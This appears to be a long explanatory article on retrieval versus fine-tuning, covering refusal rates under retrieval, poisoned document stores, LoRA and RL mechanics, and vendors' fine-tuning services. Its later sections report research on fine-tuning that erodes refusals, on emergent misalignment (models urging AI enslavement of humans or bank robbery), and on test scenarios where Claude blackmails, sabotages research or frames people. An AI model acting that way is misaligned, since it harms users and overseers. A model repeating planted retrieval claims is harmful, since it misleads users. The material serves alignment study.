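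*IRB* (2026), however, found that leading models which know the answer tend to keep it when the search returns the wrong material. This may be because ordinary search errors bring up irrelevant passages, which are easier to disregard than a convincing fake. Overall accuracy still fell sharply. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) compared 31 open-weight models and found that larger ones generally rely more on memory. But for Qwen3-14B, rephrasing the question changed how often the model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. A company therefore has to test its own prompt and documents together, rather than rely on a model's reputation for following sources.

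### What happens to refusals

Companies add retrieval to improve answers to ordinary questions, but it can also change how a model handles dangerous ones. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, a Bloomberg study, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models from 2023 and 2024: four Llama models, two versions of Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Medium, Gemma 7B, Zephyr, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Keyword search fetched five Wikipedia paragraphs for each question, and a safety classifier judged the answers. Retrieval led to large increases in unsafe answers in eight of the eleven models. For Llama 3 8B, the rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust.

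Dangerous information in Wikipedia cannot fully explain the unsafe answers, because models also gave them when the retrieved paragraphs were harmless. Only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs included a harmful answer. With the harmless sets, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time and GPT-4o did so 11.4% of the time, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o without retrieval. In one case, a model turned a passage about police use of GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In others, the models added harmful details from memory, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training mostly covers questions asked without documents and carries over poorly to summarising sources.

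A follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), supports only part of this. It gave five small open-weight models harmful questions and varied the documents supplied with them. All five gave harmful answers most often when a document contained the requested information. When the documents covered the topic but lacked the answer, three models stayed near or below their usual rate, Phi-4's rate rose slightly, and only Qwen 2.5 7B got clearly worse. When asked how to disperse a chemical agent, Qwen wrote that the documents didn't contain the information, then listed steps anyway. Every model gave harmful answers least often with random harmless documents, so longer context alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

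The two studies agree about harmful documents but not about harmless ones. Part of the difference may come from how they sorted the documents. The Bloomberg team counted a passage as unsafe only if both of its AI judges flagged it, so some passages classed as harmless may have held useful details. The models also differed, and neither study covers today's leading ones. Still, both found that retrieval can weaken refusals without any change to the weights. A company that tested its model's refusals before connecting documents should test them again.

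### Correcting and tracing answers

Some errors are much easier to fix with retrieval than with training. Lewis and colleagues asked the same model about 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, with questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" and a Wikipedia index from one date or the other. The model named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. Replacing the index was enough to update the answers. But with the 2016 index, the model named only 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly, so a company that forgets to update its documents will get old answers.

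Staff can also read what is in a document store. If the insurer's chatbot quotes a cancelled discount, they can look up which passages were in the context, find the old leaflet and delete it. They have to remove every copy and every overlapping chunk, but they can check that they have done so. Fine-tuning can add facts too, but it leaves no separate entry to delete, and training on newer text doesn't reliably displace an old fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied cases where a model's weights held both an outdated fact and its replacement, and the model still gave the outdated one. Adding a date to the prompt led the model to give the newer fact in 61% to 81% of these cases.

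Deleting a document from the retrieval store doesn't remove the same information from the model's weights. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in one set for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. An and colleagues gave their models randomly chosen documents and told them to use only those. Phi-3 Medium still answered 28.8% of harmless factual questions correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1.9%. A company that must stop its chatbot from revealing something therefore has to consider what is in the model's weights as well as what is in the store.

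Anyone who can add to the store can change the answers. An attacker might plant a false page on a website that the system searches, or a careless employee might upload a draft. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o abandoned correct knowledge in 56.8% of cases when all the passages were false, and that even one false passage in three made this more common. Small models do worse. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models that had read a misleading passage repeated the planted claim in 59.6% of their answers and were correct in only 4.3%.

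Citations should help users catch such errors, and they matter to a company that may have to answer for what its chatbot tells customers. But the model generates the citations too, and it can cite a relevant document that doesn't support the claim. Michaels and Johnson gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ten scientific documents per question, some of them irrelevant. Of the documents the models cited, 90% of GPT-5.5's and all of Claude's were relevant, but an AI judge found that they supported only 42% of the claims in GPT-5.5's answers and 53% of those in Claude's. The test had just 47 questions and a single judge, and an unsupported claim may still be true. When a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, received only selected chunks, 74% of its claims were supported. Filtering those chunks further and removing bad citations raised this to 76%, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

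## What does fine-tuning do to a model's weights?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by repeating a small calculation, called a training step, often hundreds or thousands of times.

### One training step

Suppose an insurer fine-tunes a model on its own letters, and one letter contains the phrase "within 30 days". The model reads the text up to "30" and predicts the next token. To keep the numbers simple, say it gives "days" a probability of 50%, "hours" 30% and "weeks" 20%.

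The training software then computes the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. For language models, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token. Here it is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A probability of 100% would give a loss of zero.

Next, the software computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It starts with the scores that the softmax formula turns into probabilities. Each score's gradient is its token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the true one. That gives −0.5 for "days", 0.3 for "hours" and 0.2 for "weeks". The software works backwards from these values through the layers until it has a gradient for every weight.

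Finally, it updates the weights:

θ_new = θ − ηg

where θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. To see the direction of the change, imagine applying this formula to the three scores themselves with a learning rate of 1. The probability of "days" would rise to 68%, and the loss would fall to 0.38. Real steps are far smaller, and the software averages the gradient over a batch of examples so that no single letter dominates. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, a service for training models, has one command that computes the gradient and another that updates the weights, so developers can control each part.

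A full training step makes a small change to almost every weight. Some researchers have reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of the weights, but Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that rounding caused this in their own tests. They had stored the weights in a format with few digits, and many updates were too small to change the stored values. When they used a more precise format, the model performed just as well and training no longer left weights unchanged.

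### Four training signals

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on requests paired with the answers a company wants. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, the loss is −log π(y|x), which is the token-by-token loss summed over the answer. Minimizing this loss pushes the model towards the paired answer, even if it would have given a different one that was just as good. Google Cloud suggests hundreds to thousands of examples and recommends the method for tasks such as sorting messages into categories, extracting names, and following a strict format or house style.

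Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one of which people prefer. It suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as a helpful tone. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

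Here π₀ is the model before preference training and π is the model being trained. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β is positive, and when it is larger, a smaller shift from the original model is enough to lower the loss.

Each logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more likely an answer has become. At the start both are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. A post on Google's developer forum, *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, recommends supervised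 fine-tuning on the preferred answers before DPO.

In reinforcement learning, the company supplies requests and a way to grade answers, and the model writes the answers itself. The loss for each answer is −A log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives answer y to request x, and the advantage A is the answer's score minus the average for its group. Suppose the model writes four database queries and only one works. If a working query scores 1 and a broken one scores 0, the average is 0.25, so the working query has an advantage of 0.75 and each broken one has −0.25, before any rescaling. The update makes the working query more likely and the broken ones less likely. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and that request adds nothing to the update.

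Google Cloud's customers can combine up to 16 grading methods, including exact matching, a Python program and a Gemini model. Google recommends reinforcement learning for tasks with several steps of reasoning or answers that software can verify. Reinforcement learning tends to change how a model approaches a problem. In maths experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, models began to write longer reasoning, backtrack and check their own work.

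Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of a model's training on a company's own documents. The model learns to predict every token of the text, without requests or graded answers. This uses much more data than the other methods and tends to change what the model knows about a field. The information company Thomson Reuters adopted it after trying simpler methods, according to Lorica (2026) in *What I learned from companies training their own models*. Fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning had improved performance on the tasks the company cared about, but other abilities got worse. Thomson Reuters now continues pretraining an open-weight model on its own data, then applies several stages of post-training.

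### How LoRA works

Full fine-tuning is expensive partly because the software has to store a gradient and running averages for every weight, often with more digits than the weights themselves. It usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). LoRA avoids most of this by freezing each weight matrix W and adding a trained product of two thin matrices:

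W′ = W + γBA

Training changes only B and A, while γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together, B and A contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 trained numbers, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in W. B starts as all zeros, so at first the tuned model behaves exactly like the original.

In *LoRA*, Hu and colleagues (2021) cut the number of trained weights in GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed for training by a factor of three. They recommended adapting only the matrices in the attention layers, which leaves out most of a model's weights.

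LoRA saves less on computation. For each token, full fine-tuning of our example matrix takes about 50.3 million multiplications. One third of these produce the prediction, one third carry the gradient back to earlier layers, and one third compute the gradient for W. LoRA skips the last third but adds a little work for A and B, for a total of about 33.9 million. That is about 67% of the computation for full fine-tuning, although LoRA trains only 0.78% as many numbers.

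After training, a company can permanently add γBA to W, and the tuned model runs as fast as the original. The company can instead keep the addition, called an adapter, as a separate file. One server can then hold one copy of the original model and many adapters, and use different adapters for different customers at the same time.

### Why a small adapter can have a large effect

The product BA has the same dimensions as W, and training can make nearly all of its 16.8 million entries nonzero. A low rank limits how varied the change can be, but not how large it is. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a. If we leave out γ, the adapter multiplies b by the product of a and the input, then adds the result to the layer's output. For example, let W be the identity matrix, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 10). The input (1, 1) gave (1, 1) before and now gives (1, 11). This adapter changes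 only the second entry of the output, and does so for every input whose first entry isn't zero, but training can make b arbitrarily large.

These pushes can occur at every layer and for every token, and later layers pass them on. A whole prompt can change a model's answers a great deal. Dherin and colleagues showed that its effect on one token in one block is equivalent to a rank-one change to that block's weights. LoRA makes a fixed change of this type to many weight matrices at once.

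Thinking Machines Lab tested very small adapters on maths problems. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million trained weights, 0.04% as many as the model itself. When trained with reinforcement learning, it reached about the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. The number of trained weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change.

### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

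In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman and colleagues (2024) found a trade-off between learning new skills and retaining old ones. They trained models on code and maths, then tested how much of their earlier ability remained. After continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of code, a fully tuned model scored 0.545 on these tests, compared with 0.617 for a rank-256 LoRA model. After supervised training on coding instructions, the scores were 0.414 for full tuning and 0.509 for rank-64 LoRA. In maths, the scores after continued pretraining were nearly equal, at 0.613 and 0.616. Longer training generally made models forget more.

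Thinking Machines Lab concluded a year later that LoRA can learn just as well as full fine-tuning. Its researchers tried ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium-sized sets of instruction and reasoning examples, LoRA with enough rank reached the same loss from the same number of examples. This depended on several conditions:

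- **LoRA has to cover all the layers, especially the MLPs.** Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the MLPs alone, even with slightly more trained numbers (0.25 billion compared with 0.24 billion).
- **The adapter needs enough capacity for the data.** When the researchers trained a low-rank adapter for long enough, its progress slowed.
- **LoRA needs a higher learning rate.** The best value was about ten times the best value for full fine-tuning.
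- **Batches can't be too large.** LoRA fell behind on large batches in some tests, and a higher rank didn't help.

Differences in the amount of data probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* gives a rule of thumb that an adapter should have at least as many trained weights as there are tokens in the training answers. A company with 1,000 examples and 500 tokens per answer has 500,000 tokens, so even the rank-1 adapter, with 3 million weights, is big enough. A rank-256 adapter on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 0.70 billion weights, far fewer than the 20 billion tokens of code in the 2024 study.

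Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in this result because its Tinker service offers only LoRA. However, it published its settings, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* guide explains how to reproduce the work. The experiments measured how well models learned the new material, but they don't show how much the models forgot.

Other studies suggest that LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning, though it can still forget a lot. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), LoRA forgot less even when both methods had learned the new task equally well. But it forgot more at high learning rates, and LoRA needs higher rates to learn well. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), ordinary LoRA caused a substantial drop in earlier abilities. Adding a penalty for changes likely to damage those abilities reduced the drop by about 4 percentage points. A model can lose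 abilities even though its original weights are frozen, because the adapter changes the calculations that use them.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The type of training also affects forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They used the same requests for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and trained dozens of models with different settings. They tested the models on unrelated tasks, such as general knowledge, common sense and programming.

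Models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new tasks while their earlier abilities stayed nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores, but only with a substantial loss of earlier abilities. The difference was greatest in maths, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp fall in scores on the other tests.

Shenfeld and colleagues explained this with a simpler experiment. They trained a small network to tell whether images showed even or odd digits, and counted any digit of the right kind as a correct answer. For an image of a 4, both "4" and "8" are correct. If the network already leans towards "4", reinforcement learning rewards that answer and does little to change it. A supervised example might have the label "8", which pulls the network away from "4" without making it more accurate.

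Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, so the trained model tends to stay close to the original. The shift in output probabilities on the new task (measured by KL divergence) predicted forgetting better than the size of the weight change did.

Reinforcement learning also pushes models away from wrong answers, which ordinary supervised training doesn't do. Shenfeld and colleagues used two more methods to test whether this explained the difference in forgetting, and found that forgetting depended instead on whether the answers came from the model itself. Training the model only on its own correct answers gave results much like full reinforcement learning. Training it on right and wrong answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

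Supervised training can therefore cause little forgetting if the examples are chosen well. In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the network's original answers. The network forgot even less after supervised training on those labels than after reinforcement learning. A company can approximate this by sampling several answers from the model and training it on the correct ones, instead of on answers written by staff.

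These experiments used a language model with 3 billion weights, a robot model with 7 billion, and toy networks. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether the pattern holds for the largest models, or exactly why larger shifts damage earlier abilities.

### Does fine-tuning add abilities or bring them out?

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and later training mainly brings them out. The hypothesis is hardest to confirm or rule out for reinforcement learning. There, the model trains on its own answers, so it seems able to learn only from things it can already do at least occasionally.

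Thinking Machines Lab's estimates suggest that reinforcement learning supplies little new information. A single grade at the end of an attempt provides roughly one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. One of the lab's maths runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, roughly the size of a plain text file of 7,000 words. Google Cloud's current guidance, from November 2026, is consistent with this, though it is a seller's advice rather than an experiment. According to the guidance, dozens to a few hundred requests are often enough for reinforcement learning. It would be surprising if a model could learn a new field from so few.

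More direct evidence comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. This suggests that training made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, and even made them lose a few. One weakness of the test is that a model with enough attempts can sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning.

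Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found the opposite in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for over 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a broad mix of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some tasks where the starting model had failed on every attempt. They argue that many earlier studies stopped training too soon or covered too few types of problem.

Both results could be right, because training can make rare steps common and then build on them. Suppose a solution takes four steps, and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will find the whole solution about once in 100 million attempts, so no ordinary test would detect it. If training raises each step to 90%, the model will succeed 66% of the time. Whether this is a new ability depends partly on whether succeeding once in 100 million attempts already counted as having it.

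The effect of fine-tuning also depends on what was in the pretraining data, which outsiders often can't check. Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for some of its maths tests because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improved its maths. Gains in Qwen's scores might therefore come from recalling that material instead of learning something new.

Supervised training and continued pretraining can clearly supply facts and rules that never appeared in the pretraining data, since every token in the training text carries some information. Lorica describes the software company C3 AI, whose programming system is missing from public data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of the company's internal coding test. Agents and tools raised this to around 60% for leading models, but each response took about two minutes. C3 AI concluded that access to the documentation was not enough and now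 fine-tunes its own models. This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't rule out that better retrieval could have worked.

Most companies that fine-tune a model are not trying to extend the limits of its reasoning. The evidence suggests that a short reinforcement learning run on a few hundred requests will make a model more reliable at what it could already do some of the time. Agrawal and colleagues' comparison also supports this, because better prompts brought out much of the ability without any training. However, the extra gain from reinforcement learning on competition maths may have required changing the weights.

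### Who offers fine-tuning, and who holds the weights

At the end of 2026, companies can fine-tune many open-weight models but few of the leading laboratories' newest models. Among the largest laboratories, Google has the broadest fine-tuning service, with supervised, preference and reinforcement learning methods, though not on every Gemini model. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning became generally available for several Gemini 3 models on October 19 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20. The notes through November 23 list no fine-tuning for Gemini 4, which Google released in October. Google keeps the tuned models in its registry and runs them on its servers.

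OpenAI's self-service fine-tuning is limited to older models and closes to new jobs in January 2027. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's forum, a customer says that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. A company that tunes GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini on the last possible day can use the result for only eight days before the base model shuts down, unless OpenAI provides dedicated capacity.

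Anthropic's customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, through Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon made a separate copy of the model for each customer and trained that copy, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024). Only that customer could use the copy, but it stayed on Amazon's computers. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model on AWS's list of tunable models, *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. Amazon had already stopped accepting new training jobs for it in March, and on September 10 it retired the model in the only region where customers could tune it, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

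Amazon still lets customers tune its own Nova models and many open-weight ones. In March 2026 it extended supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning to 12 more open-weight models (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). One is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so companies can still fine-tune an OpenAI model even though OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service.

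Customers of Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service write the training loop, and Tinker runs it on open-weight models, the largest of which have a trillion or more weights. Customers can then download the trained weights and run them elsewhere. In July 2026 the company added its own open-weight model, Inkling, whose full weights are also on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). An adapter is useless without the model it was trained on, but a customer who has saved both can keep using them even if Tinker closes.

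## Why can narrow fine-tuning change behaviour far from its task?

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can weaken its existing skills. It can also undo some of its earlier training to refuse dangerous requests and treat users decently, even if the new examples have nothing to do with either.

### Losing refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on harmless public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images with helpful answers. Qi and colleagues then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 score how harmful each answer was from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst score. A model's rate before fine-tuning differs slightly between datasets because each dataset came with its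 own system prompt.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

Deliberately harmful examples did much more damage, but the harmless ones matter more to an ordinary company, which would have no reason to expect a problem. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that examples that always help the user may make it less likely to refuse. In both models, refusals weakened more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories.

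These rates may not apply to newer models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, it began to give slightly incoherent and misaligned answers after five to ten steps. But the researchers tested for malicious answers, not missed refusals. A company that tunes a current model has to measure how often the model refuses before and after tuning.

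### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe a stranger effect, first reported in their February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The requests didn't mention security, and the answers contained only code, with no comments. For instance, one request asked for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer also let every user of the computer alter the copy. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

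The researchers then asked the model eight questions unrelated to programming. In one, the user said they were bored. In another, the user had had enough of their husband, and a third asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers used GPT-4o to rate how harmful each answer was, and discarded incoherent answers. The tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. These answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, illegal advice and praise for Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

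The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, and the effect was nearly absent in weaker models. The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model, was below 10%. A company could easily miss the problem even in GPT-4o, where four out of five answers were acceptable. Someone who read five answers would see nothing wrong about a third of the time.

Three control experiments help to narrow down the cause. Betley and colleagues trained some models on secure code in the same way, and others to comply with harmful requests. In the third control, they used the same insecure code but changed the user's message to ask for it, for example for a lesson on security. None of these models became broadly misaligned. The third control is the most informative because only the reason for the answers had changed. The researchers concluded that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, as well as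 their content.

The second control also shows that emergent misalignment is different from no longer refusing harmful requests, so a test for one can miss the other. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests didn't start volunteering malicious advice.

The format of a question also affects how often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers rose in every model they had trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed normal when asked plain questions. They also trained GPT-4o on number sequences from a model instructed to be "evil and misaligned", and these sequences often included numbers like 666. The tuned model gave the most misaligned answers when the format of the questions resembled that of the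 training examples.

The problem also appears in models without safety training. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model, gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code. But it answered everything with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task, where it is hard to tell whether an answer shows malice or is just insecure code.

### A character already present in the model

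A model's pretraining text includes the words of careful engineers, swindlers and film villains. To predict it well, the model has to represent what kind of person is speaking. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that training on bad answers strengthens the model's representation of a character who would give them, which then affects its answers to other questions.

A simplified calculation shows how a narrow task could have this effect. Suppose the model's answers come from a mix of characters:

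P(y | x) = Σ_c P(c) P(y | x, c)

Here P(c) is the weight of character c, and P(y | x, c) is the probability that this character gives answer y to request x. Suppose a malicious character has a weight of 1% and writes flawed code 90% of the time, while a careful character has a weight of 99% and writes flawed code 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one flawed answer raises the malicious character's weight to 48%, and a second raises it to 99%. That weight applies to every question, including those about husbands and boredom. But if the user asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it, so the example would hardly change the weights. This matches the third control experiment. Real training doesn't carry out this calculation, but it can also lower the loss by strengthening whatever makes the training answers more likely.

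Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the model's activations a as a sum of directions:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction dᵢ represents a feature, such as a topic or a tone, and fᵢ measures how active it is. The researchers trained their autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o as the model processed pretraining text. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, nearly all inactive at any one moment.

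They also made many more misaligned models to study by generating 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on either kind of wrong answer, but not after training on correct ones. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice told them to rob a bank.

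To find the features responsible, Wang and colleagues compared activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They used activation steering to test 1,000 features whose activity had increased, then selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters in pretraining text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned without changing its weights, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that changing the feature changed the behaviour.

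Several of the other features were linked to sarcasm, so the bad character a model takes on isn't always malicious. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did lead to factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice were also more likely to give absurd answers than those trained on subtly wrong advice.

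Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became misaligned. A grade contains far too little information to describe a malicious character, so the model probably had one already. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to playing a "bad boy persona".

Later studies found similar features in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, examined four open-weight models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by steering individual features. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning, which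 answers the objection that researchers might only be describing damage caused by fine-tuning.

### Other explanations and limits

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a different explanation, that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. To distinguish between the two explanations, the paper proposes training a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve the base model's answers to questionnaires in the voices of many characters. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, a shift between characters would be enough to explain the effect.

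Another possibility is that behaving badly in general is easier to learn than behaving badly on one task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to see whether training could settle on a narrower solution. They found no strong case of a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned. That fits this explanation, although other schedules might still find a narrower solution. Misalignment was broad but uneven, and the original model's activations on a question partly predicted how badly the tuned model would answer it, so some of the unevenness came from the original model.

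The type of training data also limits how widely the result applies. Most of the experiments used data at least partly generated by another language model. Wrong answers written by people also led to broad misalignment, but those models tended to be incoherent as well. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, it scored zero on their main misalignment test, though it became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight. Betley and colleagues add that their test questions may not predict harm in practical use. The evidence therefore doesn't suggest that fine-tuning on a company's ordinary letters will make a model malicious. A large collection of old support chats full of bad advice would be a more plausible danger.

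It is less clear whether examples in a prompt can have the same effect without fine-tuning. According to a referee's summary in the *Peer Review File* for Betley and colleagues' article, the effect didn't appear with in-context learning, though longer prompts or newer models might give different results. Prompts can activate the relevant features, since the toxic persona feature responds strongly to messages that ask a model to play an unrestrained character. The Grok episode of July 2025 also shows that instructions alone can lead to extreme replies. It remains uncertain whether a prompt full of flawed code would do so without such an instruction.

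### When good training fails to spread

A few thousand bad examples can spoil a model's general conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that whether a similar number of good ones improves it depends heavily on the examples. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets, then measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could reach its goal by doing so.

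| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

About 10,000 demonstrations of the right behaviour, in scenarios much like the test, barely helped, but adding reasons helped a great deal. The advice dataset did as well as one 28 times its size, even though the AI in it only talks to a user and never has to act. The quality of the advice also mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without this step the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

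The mix of characters may explain this, though Kutasov and colleagues didn't test that explanation. An example shifts the mix only if some characters would be much more likely than others to produce it. Many characters would decline to blackmail an engineer, including one that didn't notice the opportunity or one that feared being caught. A careful explanation of why blackmail is wrong is stronger evidence of a decent character. Hidden flaws in code are also strong evidence about character, because a decent assistant would rarely write them.

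Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, as if its safety training were partly tied to the character of that name. The researchers therefore tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

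A model can score well on scenarios like those in its training and still misbehave in others. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. In the Sonnet 4 experiments, training on scenarios similar to the test also improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

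Other results are mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse only in situations close to those in the documents, and the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On realistic chat and agent tests, models scored similarly whether the documents were about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The choice of documents or model may explain why OpenAI's results differ from Anthropic's.

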